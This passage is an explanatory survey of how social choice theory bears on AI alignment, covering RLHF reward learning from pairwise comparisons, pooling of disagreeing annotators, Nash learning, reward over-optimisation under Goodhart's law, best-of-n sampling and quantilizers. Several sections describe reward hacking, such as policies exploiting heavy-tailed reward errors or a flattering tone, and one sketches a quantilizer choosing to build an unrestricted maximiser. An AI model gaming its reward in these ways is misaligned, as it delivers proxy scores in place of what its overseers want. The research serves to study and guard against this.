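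Agreement among voters or states also reduces the possible loss. When an outcome's disutility to each voter is its distance from them, and a share x of the voters prefers a to b, the total disutility of a is at most 2/x − 1 times that of b. The limit is 3 for an even split, 2 for a two-thirds majority and about 1.2 if nine tenths agree.

How often people answer inconsistently can also give some indication of the size of a difference, if they make more mistakes when two options are close in value. In a model of this kind, *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) finds that the distortion of the Borda and Copeland rules stays within a limit that doesn't grow with the number of options. The limit rises as people's choices become more consistent, because consistent choices reveal only the order.

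When none of these conditions holds, a few questions about magnitude can remove much of the loss. Shah describes a method that asks each voter for her ranking and for her exact utility for a few options. With k utility questions, the distortion grows at most as the k-th root of the number of options. For 10,000 options, that root is 100 with two questions and 10 with four. Voters may not need to give exact numbers. *The Distortion of Threshold Approval Multiwinner Voting* (2026) studies voters who report which options are worth more than each of t fixed amounts. For a committee of fixed size chosen from m options, the distortion of the best lottery grows as m^(1/(t+1)). With 10,000 options, this is 100 for one threshold and 10 for three.

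## Learning a reward from pairwise comparisons

Developers of language models such as ChatGPT and Claude also rely heavily on rankings. Nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but people can usually say which of two answers is better. Developers collect many of these judgments, infer a numerical score from them, and train the language model to give answers that score highly.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). An annotator sees a prompt and two responses, and picks the one she prefers. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which assigns a single number to any response to a prompt. They then adjust the language model to produce responses with high rewards. A penalty keeps the language model close to its original behavior, because optimizing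 a learned reward too hard can make the responses worse. A popular variant, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the separate reward model but relies on the same assumptions about people's choices.

### Reading size from frequency

The sizes of the rewards matter because training often improves some responses at the expense of others. To get sizes from choices, developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If responses A and B have rewards r(A) and r(B), the probability that an annotator picks A is

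P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Equal rewards give each response a probability of 1/2. If A's reward is higher by 1, she picks A 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 5, she picks A 99.3% of the time. Solving for the difference gives

r(A) − r(B) = ln(P / (1 − P)).

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response that wins 60% of comparisons with a rival has a reward 0.4 higher than the rival's, and one that wins 90% has a reward 2.2 higher. The model derives this cardinal scale from inconsistent answers, on the assumption that people choose less consistently when two options are closer in value.

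Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, discuss a general version in which the probability of a choice is proportional to e^(β × utility). Here β measures how reliably a person picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random. As β grows, she makes fewer mistakes, and her choices eventually reveal only the order of the options. They object that people also make systematic mistakes, such as choosing differently because of how the options are framed.

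An annotator may also have no view at all. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that this is common with complex questions about values. An even split between two responses could then mean that they are equally good or that the annotators were answering more or less arbitrarily. The paper proposes judging the strength of the signal by how consistent each person's attitude is.

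### A typo and a medical error

Even perfectly consistent answers can give the wrong sizes for differences in reward. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) compare removing an obvious spelling mistake from a response with replacing dangerous medical advice with accurate advice. Nearly everyone prefers the corrected response in both cases. If the corrected spelling wins 99% of comparisons and the corrected advice wins 99.5%, the differences in reward are 4.6 and 5.3, so the medical correction seems only about 15% more valuable. If annotators noticed the typo more often than the medical error, correcting the typo would seem more valuable.

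How often people choose one response over another shows how easily they can tell which is better. This frequency indicates how much better the response is only when the comparison is hard because the two responses are close in value. Most datasets include only one comparison of each pair, so the reward model has to estimate the frequency from choices between other responses.

Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 test examples during a DPO run to see whether training involved trade-offs. The average error fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a larger error than they started with. The labels did not show whether the examples that improved were more important than those that got worse.

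### Two developers with the same data

Whitfill and Slocum also prove that no method using only comparisons between responses to the same prompt can always select the language model a developer most prefers. Every such method fails for some combination of preferences and available models.

The proof needs only two models that differ on two prompts. Model 1 responds better to the first prompt, and model 2 responds better to the second. Two developers agree on both judgments, but one cares more about the first prompt and prefers model 1, while the other cares more about the second and prefers model 2. Each label concerns a single prompt, so both developers give the same labels, however many they give. Any method must therefore select the same model for both, and one of them gets the model she likes less.

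Choosing between language models from pairwise comparisons is a decision under uncertainty. Whitfill and Slocum point out that a model corresponds to an act, with prompts as the states and responses as the outcomes. The labels show only which model does better on each prompt, so counting wins is equivalent to likely dominance and has the same weakness of ignoring how much better a response is. In their example, one model makes a medical correction worth 100 units of utility, while the other makes two stylistic improvements worth 0.2 each and wins by two prompts to one.

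The theorem assumes that each label records only the order of two responses, so it doesn't rule out inferring how much better one response is from how often annotators disagree with themselves. The typo example is the better argument against that inference. The theorem also doesn't cover comparisons between prompts. A developer could say whether she would rather correct the medical error or the typo, and that answer would be ordinal too. With enough such answers, including choices between lotteries, she could build a cardinal scale.

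### Asking what people would pay

Whitfill and Slocum instead asked annotators directly for the size of each preference. Five annotators labeled more than 25,000 pairs of responses with the most they would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one. This reportedly took 6–10% longer than just choosing. The label was 6.34 for a pair that contrasted a full answer about data structures with the spreadsheet error "#NAME?". It was 0.13 for a pair in which both responses explained "nuclear family" adequately.

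The researchers then trained models so that differences in reward matched these payments as closely as possible. If each payment equals the true difference in utility, this method selects the preferred model given enough labels.

In the first experiment, two models differed on only three prompts, so annotators could also compare the models as wholes. Across 401 cases, training on payments favored the model the annotator preferred 90.3% of the time, compared with 83.3% for training on ordinal labels. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases, where their success rates were 91.7% and 33.3%. These rates add up to more than 100% because either choice counted as correct when the annotator was indifferent, which they imply happened in 12 cases. In the other 36, training on payments favored the preferred model 32 times and training on ordinal labels four times. The sizes of the preferences mattered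 a great deal when the methods disagreed, but ordinal labels alone were enough in most cases overall.

The second experiment used simulated preferences. A reward model scored pairs of responses, and the researchers trained one language model on the exact differences between the scores and another on only which score was higher. The model trained on exact differences achieved a 50% higher average reward, and did better after 2,000 training steps than the other after 14,000. This shows how useful perfect information about the size of each preference would be. But people can't supply such exact differences, and the same reward model both provided the labels and judged the results.

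The third experiment used the annotators' real labels to train a model with 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The first four rows of the table show how often each method ranked the annotator's preferred response higher. The last row shows the win rate against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark.

| | Ordinal labels | Payment labels |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
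| Pairs weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The pattern fits the theory, since training on payments did better on important differences and worse on style, but the evidence is weak. Across all pairs, both methods were barely better than chance, and both models lost more than 94% of their Arena-Hard comparisons. The results also depended on the strength of the penalty that kept the model near its original behavior. With a weaker penalty, training on payment labels reached 65% on all pairs and training on ordinal labels reached 50%, while a stronger penalty reduced both to 34%.

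The payments are also imperfect measures of utility. Annotators only stated what they would pay, although Whitfill and Slocum cite research finding that stated and actual payments usually don't differ much. The method assumes that utility is linear in money, so a $5 improvement is worth five times a $1 improvement. To make annotators comparable, Whitfill and Slocum divided each annotator's figures by the standard deviation of those figures. But each annotator labeled different pairs, so this would shrink the figures of someone who happened to see more serious errors. In a separate check, annotators agreed only about 67% of the time.

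Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people may have values they can't put on one scale, and that reward learning suits only narrow tasks where people are willing to trade those values off against each other.

Asking people for a few grades, such as "slightly better" and "much better", is easier than asking for payments, but developers then have to decide how much more a strong preference should count than a weak one. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) notes that current methods mostly use rules of thumb for this, and instead uses a statistical method designed for ordered categories. The method's predictions were within one grade of the annotator's answer about 85% of the time. Developers don't have to choose the spacing between grades by hand, but the preference strengths the method infers still depend on a statistical model of how people use the grades.

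*Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (2026) tested whether using the sizes of the gaps between reward scores helps in training image generators. Training on full reward scores gave better results on all five measures than training only on which image was best. But keeping only the winner also discards the order of the other images, so this comparison alone doesn't show how much the gap sizes contributed.

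### Pooling people who disagree

The theorem about two developers doesn't involve disagreement within the data. In practice, developers combine choices from many people, so how often an option is chosen also depends on how many people hold each view.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to college and can mention the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and find the information slightly unhelpful, losing 1 unit of utility each, while each of the other 20% gains 100. Mentioning the grant then raises average utility by 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 1 = 19.2. But 80% of comparisons favor leaving it out, so the Bradley–Terry formula gives that response a reward 1.4 higher. The formula treats the split between two groups as if one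 typical user were somewhat unsure.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with more than two responses, the learned rewards rank responses by their Borda counts, which here means each response's average chance of winning against the others. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. When the rewards fit the data as well as possible, each response's predicted average chance of winning equals its actual average chance. Raising a response's reward raises its predicted chance, so a response that wins more often must have a higher reward. The proof assumes unlimited data, randomly chosen pairs and no restrictions on the rewards.

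The learned ranking can be wrong even if the majority always prefers the response with higher average utility. Suppose 51% of people rank three responses a, b, c, while 39% rank them b, c, a and 10% rank them c, b, a. Response a gets 51% of the vote against each of the others, so its average vote share is 51%. Response b gets 49% against a and 90% against c, an average of 69.5%, so it has the highest reward. But if the first group cares far more about getting a than anyone cares about the other differences, a has the highest average utility.

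The order of the rewards does match the order of average utilities under some conditions. For example, they match if people's utilities for each response vary around its average with the same distribution, independently across responses. The Pell Grant example violates this condition because a minority cares about one response far more than anyone cares about the other.

Learned rewards can share the Borda count's problem with clones. Halpern and colleagues point out that adding near-copies of a response to the data can change the rewards of other responses, and that language models often produce many paraphrases of the same answer. Many developers also label each pair with only the majority's choice, which discards how often people preferred each response. The rewards then follow Copeland's rule, and a 51% majority counts as much as a 99% majority.

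Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a range of possible scores for each response, so that a wide range reveals disagreement. They tested this on data in which annotators had judged some pairs of responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, and they trained the reward models without labels showing which standard applied to each pair. The test prompts were "jailbreaks", which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on all the data scored the harmful answer above a safe one on 25.1% of these prompts. One version of the new method did so on 32.1%, but this fell to 13.4% when the researchers judged each response by a score near the bottom of its range. Its accuracy in judging helpfulness stayed at 66.2%.

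This can make a chatbot more cautious where people or goals conflict, but it doesn't show how much each side cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from pooled comparisons, however many are collected.

### How much pooling can cost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, used distortion, here a ratio of average utilities, to measure how large the loss can be. In their model, each person has utilities between 0 and 1 and chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula with differences multiplied by β. If one person compared the same responses many times, her choices would reveal the gaps between her utilities. But if each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

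(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

when there are many responses. This is about 1.1 for β = 1, 2.5 for β = 5 and 5 for β = 10. As in the earlier model of inconsistent voters, the limit rises as people answer more consistently, but it doesn't keep growing with the number of responses.

An example with β = 5 shows why. About 2.5% of people value response a at 1 and all the others at 0. The rest value a at 0 and every other response at 0.01. The minority nearly always chooses a, while the majority chooses against it only slightly more than half the time. These effects cancel, so every pair of responses splits 50–50 and the data don't distinguish a from the others, even though a has an average utility of about 0.025 and each of the others has just under 0.01. The minority's utility difference is 100 times as large as the majority's, but it moves their choices only about 40 times as far from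 an even split, because the probability of choosing a response can't exceed 100%.

For large β, RLHF's distortion is at least about twice the lowest possible, even without the penalty for changing the model's behavior. A strict limit on such changes can make the distortion much worse. Suppose the original model almost never produces response c and can't change enough to do so, so the choice is between a and b. If nearly all the comparisons were against c, the rewards for a and b mainly reflect how often each beats c. A tiny minority that loves b can make it beat c slightly more often than a does, which can give b the higher reward even if a has a far higher average utility. Gölz and colleagues show that the resulting distortion can grow exponentially with β.

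### Doing without a reward

In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) train a model to predict how likely a person is to prefer one response to another, instead of giving each response a single score. They then look for a policy, meaning a way of choosing responses at random, that no other policy beats more than half the time. During training, the language model's reward is the predicted chance that its response is preferred to one from a mixture of its current and original versions. Without limits on how far the model can change, the resulting policy is a maximal lottery.

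Nash learning can handle cycles. In one example, three groups of similar size have different preferences, so three responses form a cycle in which each beats the next with a probability of about 2/3. A reward model has to put one response first, and a tiny change in the group sizes can change which one. Nash learning produces each response about a third of the time, and such a change alters these probabilities only slightly.

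Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning achieves the lowest possible distortion in their model, with or without a limit on how far the language model can change. That minimum is still 2.5 for β = 5, because the method uses only the chance that one response beats another. In the Pell Grant example, a language model trained this way would never mention the grant, since leaving it out wins 80% of comparisons. With three equally important prompts, the method would also select two small stylistic improvements over the medical correction.

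### Information beyond the choice

Information about who is asking can sometimes make up for missing information about how strongly they prefer one response to another. If the chatbot had data on students' incomes, it could mention the grant only to those with low incomes. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends Nash learning to groups that developers specify in advance. The groups may overlap, so the method has to combine what it learns about each group a person belongs to. It achieves the same limit on distortion for every group at once, and the distortion approaches 1, meaning no loss, in groups where nearly everyone has the same favorite response.

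One test of the method used people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person for training and the held-out ratings for measuring utility. Distortion in the worst-off group averaged 1.08 with the method and 1.28 with ordinary Nash learning. Group membership doesn't lower the minimum distortion if it reveals nothing about people's preferences.

Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, propose recording how long each choice takes. They use a standard model from psychology in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it favors one option strongly enough. The larger the difference in utility, the faster the evidence accumulates and the sooner the person decides. The model gives the same choice probabilities as Bradley–Terry, but adding the response times makes it possible to estimate the average difference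 in utility across a population, even if each person is anonymous and makes only one choice.

In simulations and on data about choices between earlier and later payments, estimates that used both choices and response times approached the correct average, while those based only on choices remained biased. Current datasets for training language models don't include response times, so the method is untested for that use. It also assumes that everyone needs the same strength of evidence before deciding.

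A quick decision may also mean only that the difference was easy to see. An annotator can spot a misspelled word in a second but may need a minute to check a drug dose. Adjusting for reading time wouldn't remove this gap, so the method could still treat fixing the typo as more important than fixing the dose.

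## Does a ranking escape Goodhart's law?

A developer who trains a language model to earn high rewards from a learned reward model is optimising a proxy for what people want. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart warned that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Some hope that a ranking is safer to optimise than a score because it has no magnitudes that could be wrong. That helps if the order is right and the error comes from attaching arbitrary distances to it, but not if the ranking puts options in the wrong order.

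### Four ways a proxy fails

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, and all four can affect a ranking as easily as a score.

Regressional Goodhart occurs because selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for its noise. Suppose an editor ranks 200 short stories after one quick reading of each. The top story is probably good, but she was probably also in a good mood when she read it, so she should expect to like it less the second time.

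In extremal Goodhart, optimisation leads to options unlike those for which the proxy worked. For example, ranking answers by length may nearly match ranking them by quality if no answer is longer than a page. But without that limit, the top-ranked answers are rambling and thousands of pages long.

Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes the proxy in a way that doesn't change the target. For example, a pupil's class rank usually reflects what she has learned, but a teacher can raise her rank by altering her marks, without her learning anything more.

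Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with goals of their own. In a well-known story, which may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people began to breed cobras to collect it. A prize for whoever handed in the most dead cobras would depend only on a ranking, and would also encourage breeding.

### When the order is wrong

When each option's outcome is certain, the option with the highest score also ranks first, so replacing the scores with ranks can't correct a mistake in the scores.

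Suppose each option's proxy score is its true value plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Because the two have the same distribution, each accounts on average for half of any given score. The option with the highest score out of 100 scores about 3.5 on average and has a true value of about 1.8. Someone who could see the true values would choose an option with a true value of about 2.5. Someone who sees only how the scores rank the options picks the same option as someone who sees the scores, so they lose just as much.

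*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls regressional Goodhart the easiest form to beat, because the chooser can use Bayes' rule to discount each score for its noise. If all the scores are equally noisy, this shrinks them by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged. If some are noisier than others, the order can change. Suppose true values have a variance of 1, option A scores 3 with an error variance of 1, and option B scores 2.5 with an error variance of 0.25. The chooser should multiply A's score by 1/(1 + 1) and B's by 1/(1 + 0.25), which gives 1.5 for A and 2 for B, so she should choose B. A person who knows only that A ranks above B can't make this correction, even if she knows how noisy each score is, so discarding the magnitudes makes Goodhart's law harder to deal with in this case.

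Errors can also follow a pattern. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models a reward as a weighted average of how acceptable a response is and a spurious feature, such as a flattering tone, that happened to earn approval in the training data. Suppose the weights are 0.7 and 0.3. A response with a 90% chance of being acceptable and no flattery gets a reward of 0.63, while one with a 60% chance and as much flattery as possible gets 0.72. If a model starts by giving each response half the time, its responses are acceptable 75% of the time, and optimising the reward lowers this towards 60%. Ranking the responses by reward also puts the flattering one first.

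### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling is a good test of whether a ranking is safe to optimise, because it uses only the order of the rewards. A language model produces n responses to a prompt, and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. Changing the reward values without changing their order doesn't affect which response the developer keeps.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens in best-of-n selection as n grows. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a "gold standard" in place of people. They used it to score 100,000 pairs of responses and always labelled the higher-scoring response as better, so the labels recorded only order. They used most of these labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million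 and 3 billion parameters. They then selected responses with a proxy by best-of-n, which also uses only order, and checked the gold scores of those responses.

As n grew, the average gold score rose and then fell. To describe the curve, Gao and his coauthors measured how far selection moved the responses from the model's original behavior, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To calculate it, one takes the logarithm of how many times likelier each response has become and averages this over the responses that the new procedure produces. For best-of-n, the standard formula is ln n − (n − 1)/n. If d is the square root of this divergence, the gain in gold score closely followed

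d × (α − βd),

where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The gain is largest at d = α/(2β) and disappears at d = α/β. Since d is a square root, the peak comes at a quarter of the divergence at which nothing is left. If a proxy's gain disappeared at n = 60,000, for example, its best n would be about 32. The researchers chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

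Ordinary noise can't explain the fall, because in the example with normal errors the expected true value is always half the score, so it keeps rising with it. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, because strong selection finds responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. Larger proxies and more data reduced the problem, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

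Those experiments used models from the GPT-3 era, but later work found the same pattern in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports it for methods like DPO, which train no separate reward model. It measured success by how often GPT-4 preferred the new responses to reference answers. This measure is ordinal, so a few very bad responses can't explain the decline. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) concludes that best-of-n is vulnerable even when the only aim is to win comparisons. It proposes a variant that provably removes the problem, but acknowledges it may be too conservative in practice.

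Best-of-n may be the most widely used method of its kind, and *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) notes that few of the more sophisticated alternatives aim to prevent over-optimisation. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes one that does. The paper derives conditions under which too much selection must eventually reduce the true reward, then tunes the strength of selection to stop near the point where the true reward peaks. This method beat ordinary best-of-n in the paper's experiments.

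### How much a set of comparisons can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a developer can safely optimise a proxy trained on M comparisons. In their model, the true rewards of responses have a normal distribution, and only a share p of all responses is relevant to any one prompt. If the KL divergence is at most K, the average gain, in standard deviations of the true reward, can't exceed

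√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The second term in the braces comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and the developer knows nothing about the rest, so she can hope for no better than the best relevant response among those 2M. If every response were relevant to every prompt, raising M from 600 to 300,000 would raise this ceiling only from 3.8 to 5.2. The logarithm also suggests that the amount of optimisation, K, should grow roughly in line with ln(pM). A smaller K wastes some of the information in the data, and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

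The same paper describes a simple way to come within a constant factor of this limit. The developer has annotators compare every pair in a fixed set of about √(2M) responses. If their answers are accurate, she learns the complete order and can pick the highest-ranked response that suits the prompt, without knowing how much better it is than the others. As long as she chooses only among responses whose order she knows, having more to choose from can't leave her with a worse response. Over-optimisation becomes possible when a reward model extends the ranking to responses that nobody compared.

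To test the theory, Aouad and his coauthors repeated the 2022 design with newer models. A gold model with 70 billion parameters labelled up to 300,000 pairs, and the proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. For each proxy, they tried values of n up to 8,192 and recorded the highest average gold score. This peak grew roughly as the square root of ln M. For the smallest proxy, the square root of ln M explained 99.2% of the variation and ln M alone explained 99.0%, so the results hardly distinguish the two. Both fitted much better than growth in proportion to M or √M. The evidence for the square root was clearer with the larger proxies. As in the earlier study, the gold scores came from a reward model rather than from people.

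One remedy is to collect more comparisons as training proceeds, so that annotators judge the kinds of response the model now produces. Gao and colleagues calculate that, under simplifying assumptions, spreading reinforcement learning over k rounds with new comparisons in each raises the final gold score by βd × ln k, where β is the constant in their formula for reinforcement learning. The new comparisons also contain no magnitudes, and they help by correcting the order where it had become unreliable.

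### When the order is right and the distances are invented

Even a correct ranking can cause over-optimisation if someone averages its ranks. Suppose a chatbot's answers are brilliant, adequate or harmful, with utilities 10, 9 and 0. The developer doesn't know these utilities and scores the answers 3, 2 and 1. She can make the chatbot bolder by raising a setting b, which ranges from 0 to 1. An answer is brilliant with probability 0.6b, harmful with probability 0.4b², and otherwise adequate.

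| b | Brilliant | Adequate | Harmful | Average score | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 2.00 | 9.00 |
| 0.1 | 6% | 93.6% | 0.4% | 2.06 | 9.02 |
| 0.5 | 30% | 60% | 10% | 2.20 | 8.40 |
| 0.75 | 45% | 32.5% | 22.5% | 2.23 | 7.43 |
| 1 | 60% | 0% | 40% | 2.20 | 6.00 |

The average score is highest at b = 0.75, where more than a fifth of the answers are harmful. Average utility peaks at about b = 0.08 and then falls. This is the same rise and fall that Gao and colleagues found, although the developer's scores never put a worse answer above a better one. The error comes entirely from the equal spacing of her scores. If she scored the answers 10, 9 and 0, she would choose the right setting.

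If she could score each finished answer before sending it, the spacing would no longer matter. Best-of-n with the scores 3, 2 and 1 always keeps the best of the n answers, so a larger n can only help.

In 2022, Joar Skalse and colleagues proved a more general result about average rewards, which Aouad and colleagues summarise. Suppose that no change of policy can raise the average proxy reward while lowering the average true reward. Then, apart from trivial cases, the two rewards must rank all policies in the same order. If the policies include every possible gamble among the outcomes, ranking the outcomes correctly isn't enough to ensure this, because the proxy must match the true reward in everything except its zero and unit.

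Developers sometimes change the spacing between rewards on purpose. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) objects that an improvement of a given size counts the same under Bradley–Terry rewards however good the response already is. It recommends subtracting the reward of a reference response and replacing the result, r, with −ln(1 + e^(−r)). This keeps the order of the responses but adds diminishing returns. An improvement from −2 to −1 now adds 0.81 to the reward, while one from 2 to 3 adds only 0.08, so training gives more weight to improving poor responses than good ones.

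That may be a sensible priority, but it depends on a reference response that the developer must choose herself, because the comparisons determine only differences in reward between responses to the same prompt. Suppose one response has a reward 1 higher than another's. The transformed difference is 0.38 if the reference has the same reward as the worse response, and 0.03 if its reward is 3 lower than that. The choice of reference can therefore change how much one prompt counts relative to another by a factor of more than ten.

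### When discarding magnitudes helps

The case for using ranks is strongest when scores are occasionally wrong by an enormous amount. Suppose every response from model A is worth 2 and every response from model B is worth 1. An automatic grader scores them accurately, except that it gives 10,000 to one in every thousand of B's responses. B's average score is then about 11, while A's is 2. Comparing medians gives the right answer, as does likely dominance, since A scores higher 99.9% of the time. Capping scores at 5 also works, because it lowers B's average to about 1.004.

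*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the usual training penalty on KL divergence from the original model may not protect against errors in the reward if those errors are heavy-tailed. Errors are heavy-tailed when the chance of an error larger than t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. Some policies then earn arbitrarily high rewards with arbitrarily small divergence and almost no improvement in true utility.

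The policy in the proof produces extremely large errors more often. To gain about 10 in average reward from errors larger than t, it has to produce them in a fraction 10/t of its responses. The resulting divergence is roughly that fraction multiplied by the logarithm of the factor by which their probability rises. Suppose the original chance of an error above t is 1/t³. When t is one million, the policy raises that chance from one in 10¹⁸ to one in 100,000, a factor of ten trillion, but the divergence is only about 0.0003. By comparison, choosing the better of two responses has a divergence of 0.19. If the chance of an error fell as e^(−t) instead, the divergence would stay near 10 for very large t, so a modest limit on divergence would block the exploit.

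Bounding the reward also prevents this. If the developer replaces each reward with its percentile among the original model's responses, expressed from 0 to 1, no response can earn more than 1, so an exploit that appears once in 100,000 responses adds at most 0.00001 to the average.

However, ranks limit the damage only when someone is averaging, and don't help someone who selects the single option with the highest score. Suppose true values are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and scores are exact except that one option in 10,000 receives an enormous bonus by mistake. The bonuses vary so widely that the option with the largest bonus is selected regardless of its true value. The average true value of the selected option is about 2.5 with 100 options, 2.9 with 1,000, 1.4 with 10,000 and 0 with 100,000. Selecting the top-ranked option would give the same results. Limiting every score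 to 5 wouldn't help either, because the options with mistaken bonuses would still be at or near the top.

Kwa and colleagues prove a general version of this for a chooser who accepts any option scoring above a threshold. If errors are independent of true value and have a sufficiently heavier tail, then as the threshold rises, the average true value of the accepted options returns to that of an option picked at random. If the errors have very light tails and true value has no upper limit, this average grows without limit.

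El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also find that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy between the proxy and the goal. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which too much optimisation is merely useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Harm is more likely when the discrepancy has a long tail.

Reward models for language may not have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and his coauthors used two open models to score tens of thousands of texts, some made of random words or word fragments and some written by a chatbot. The rewards for the chatbot's texts looked roughly normal, which suggests light-tailed errors. Yet Gao and colleagues found that over-optimisation reduces true reward. Kwa and his coauthors think the most likely explanation is that errors aren't independent of quality.

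They give an example of how dependence can cause trouble even with light tails. Suppose true values are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Scores are exact for options with true values below −1 or above 1, but include an error with standard deviation 2 for the rest. An option that scores 10 is far more likely to be a mediocre one with a large positive error than one that is really worth 10. The average true value of the accepted options can't grow beyond about 1, however high the threshold rises. Ranking by score puts the same mediocre options at the top.

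Limiting rewards also does harm when extreme rewards reflect real gains or losses. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a program that trades stocks, where a few enormous gains and losses account for much of the profit. With bounded rewards, the program would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a huge one. Clipping can do less harm when the original reward wasn't the real goal. Researchers who train programs to play Atari games commonly limit each change in score to between −1 and 1. Before discarding large magnitudes, a developer needs reason to think they are more likely to be errors than real gains or losses.

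### Sampling from the top instead of taking the best

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a different safeguard in *Quantilizers* (2016). MIRI's announcement of the work, *New paper* (2015), illustrates the problem with an agent whose task is to make money on the stock market and which is indifferent to whether it causes a crash. The agent looks for the most profitable action, however strange.

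A quantilizer starts from a distribution of actions that its designers trust, such as the actions a human trader might take. It ranks these actions by the proxy and picks one at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their original probabilities. With q = 0.01, it chooses from the 1% of the human trader's likely actions that rank highest on the proxy. It uses only the order of the proxy scores, so changing the scores without changing their order doesn't affect how it chooses.

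The guarantee concerns costs that the proxy leaves out. Let D(a) be the probability of action a in the base distribution, Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer, and c(a) its hidden cost, which can't be negative. Restricting the choice to a fraction q of the distribution multiplies the probability of each remaining action by 1/q and reduces that of every other action to zero. An action on the boundary may fall partly in each group. In every case, Q(a) is at most D(a)/q. Multiplying by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

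expected cost under Q ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under D.

If a human trader's action has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a crash, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has at most a one-in-10,000 chance. The risk reaches that limit only if every dangerous action is in the top 1%.

The proof assumes nothing about the quality of the ranking, so the limit holds even if the ranking contains heavy-tailed errors or comes from expected utilities with the wrong spacing. The protection comes from the cap on how much likelier any action can become. With q = 0.01, a quantilizer can make an action at most 100 times likelier. A small KL divergence provides no such cap, so a policy could make an exploit ten trillion times likelier while barely increasing the divergence. Best-of-n sampling has a limit similar to the quantilizer's, because the selected response is one of n ordinary draws and its hidden harm can't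 exceed the total for all n. Best-of-100 therefore has at most 100 times the expected hidden harm of a single draw.

The strength of the guarantee depends on the base distribution. If a human trader had a 1% chance of causing a crash, the limit for q = 0.01 would be 100%, which guarantees nothing. *Embedded Agency* asks where a trustworthy distribution would come from and how to decide how much risk to accept when setting q. The ranking provides neither the distribution nor the acceptable level of risk.

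The limit also applies to each choice separately, so risk accumulates over many choices. Over 10,000 independent choices, a one-in-a-million risk each time adds up to about 1%, while a one-in-10,000 risk adds up to about 63%. If a crash required three particular actions in a row, and the agent quantilized each one separately, the sequence could become 100³, or one million, times more likely. Quantilizing whole plans avoids that multiplication, but it requires a trusted distribution over plans.

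The same cap limits the chance of success. If a person's ordinary plans have a one-in-a-billion chance of containing a cure for cancer, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has at most a one-in-ten-million chance of selecting one that does. Lowering q raises that limit and the limit on risk by the same factor. A quantilizer is therefore most useful for tasks that people already do safely and occasionally do very well. *Embedded Agency* adds that nothing about a quantilizer ensures that it remains one. If the trusted actions include building an ordinary maximiser, and that action ranks in the top 1%, the quantilizer may select it, and the cap wouldn't apply to what the maximiser did afterwards.
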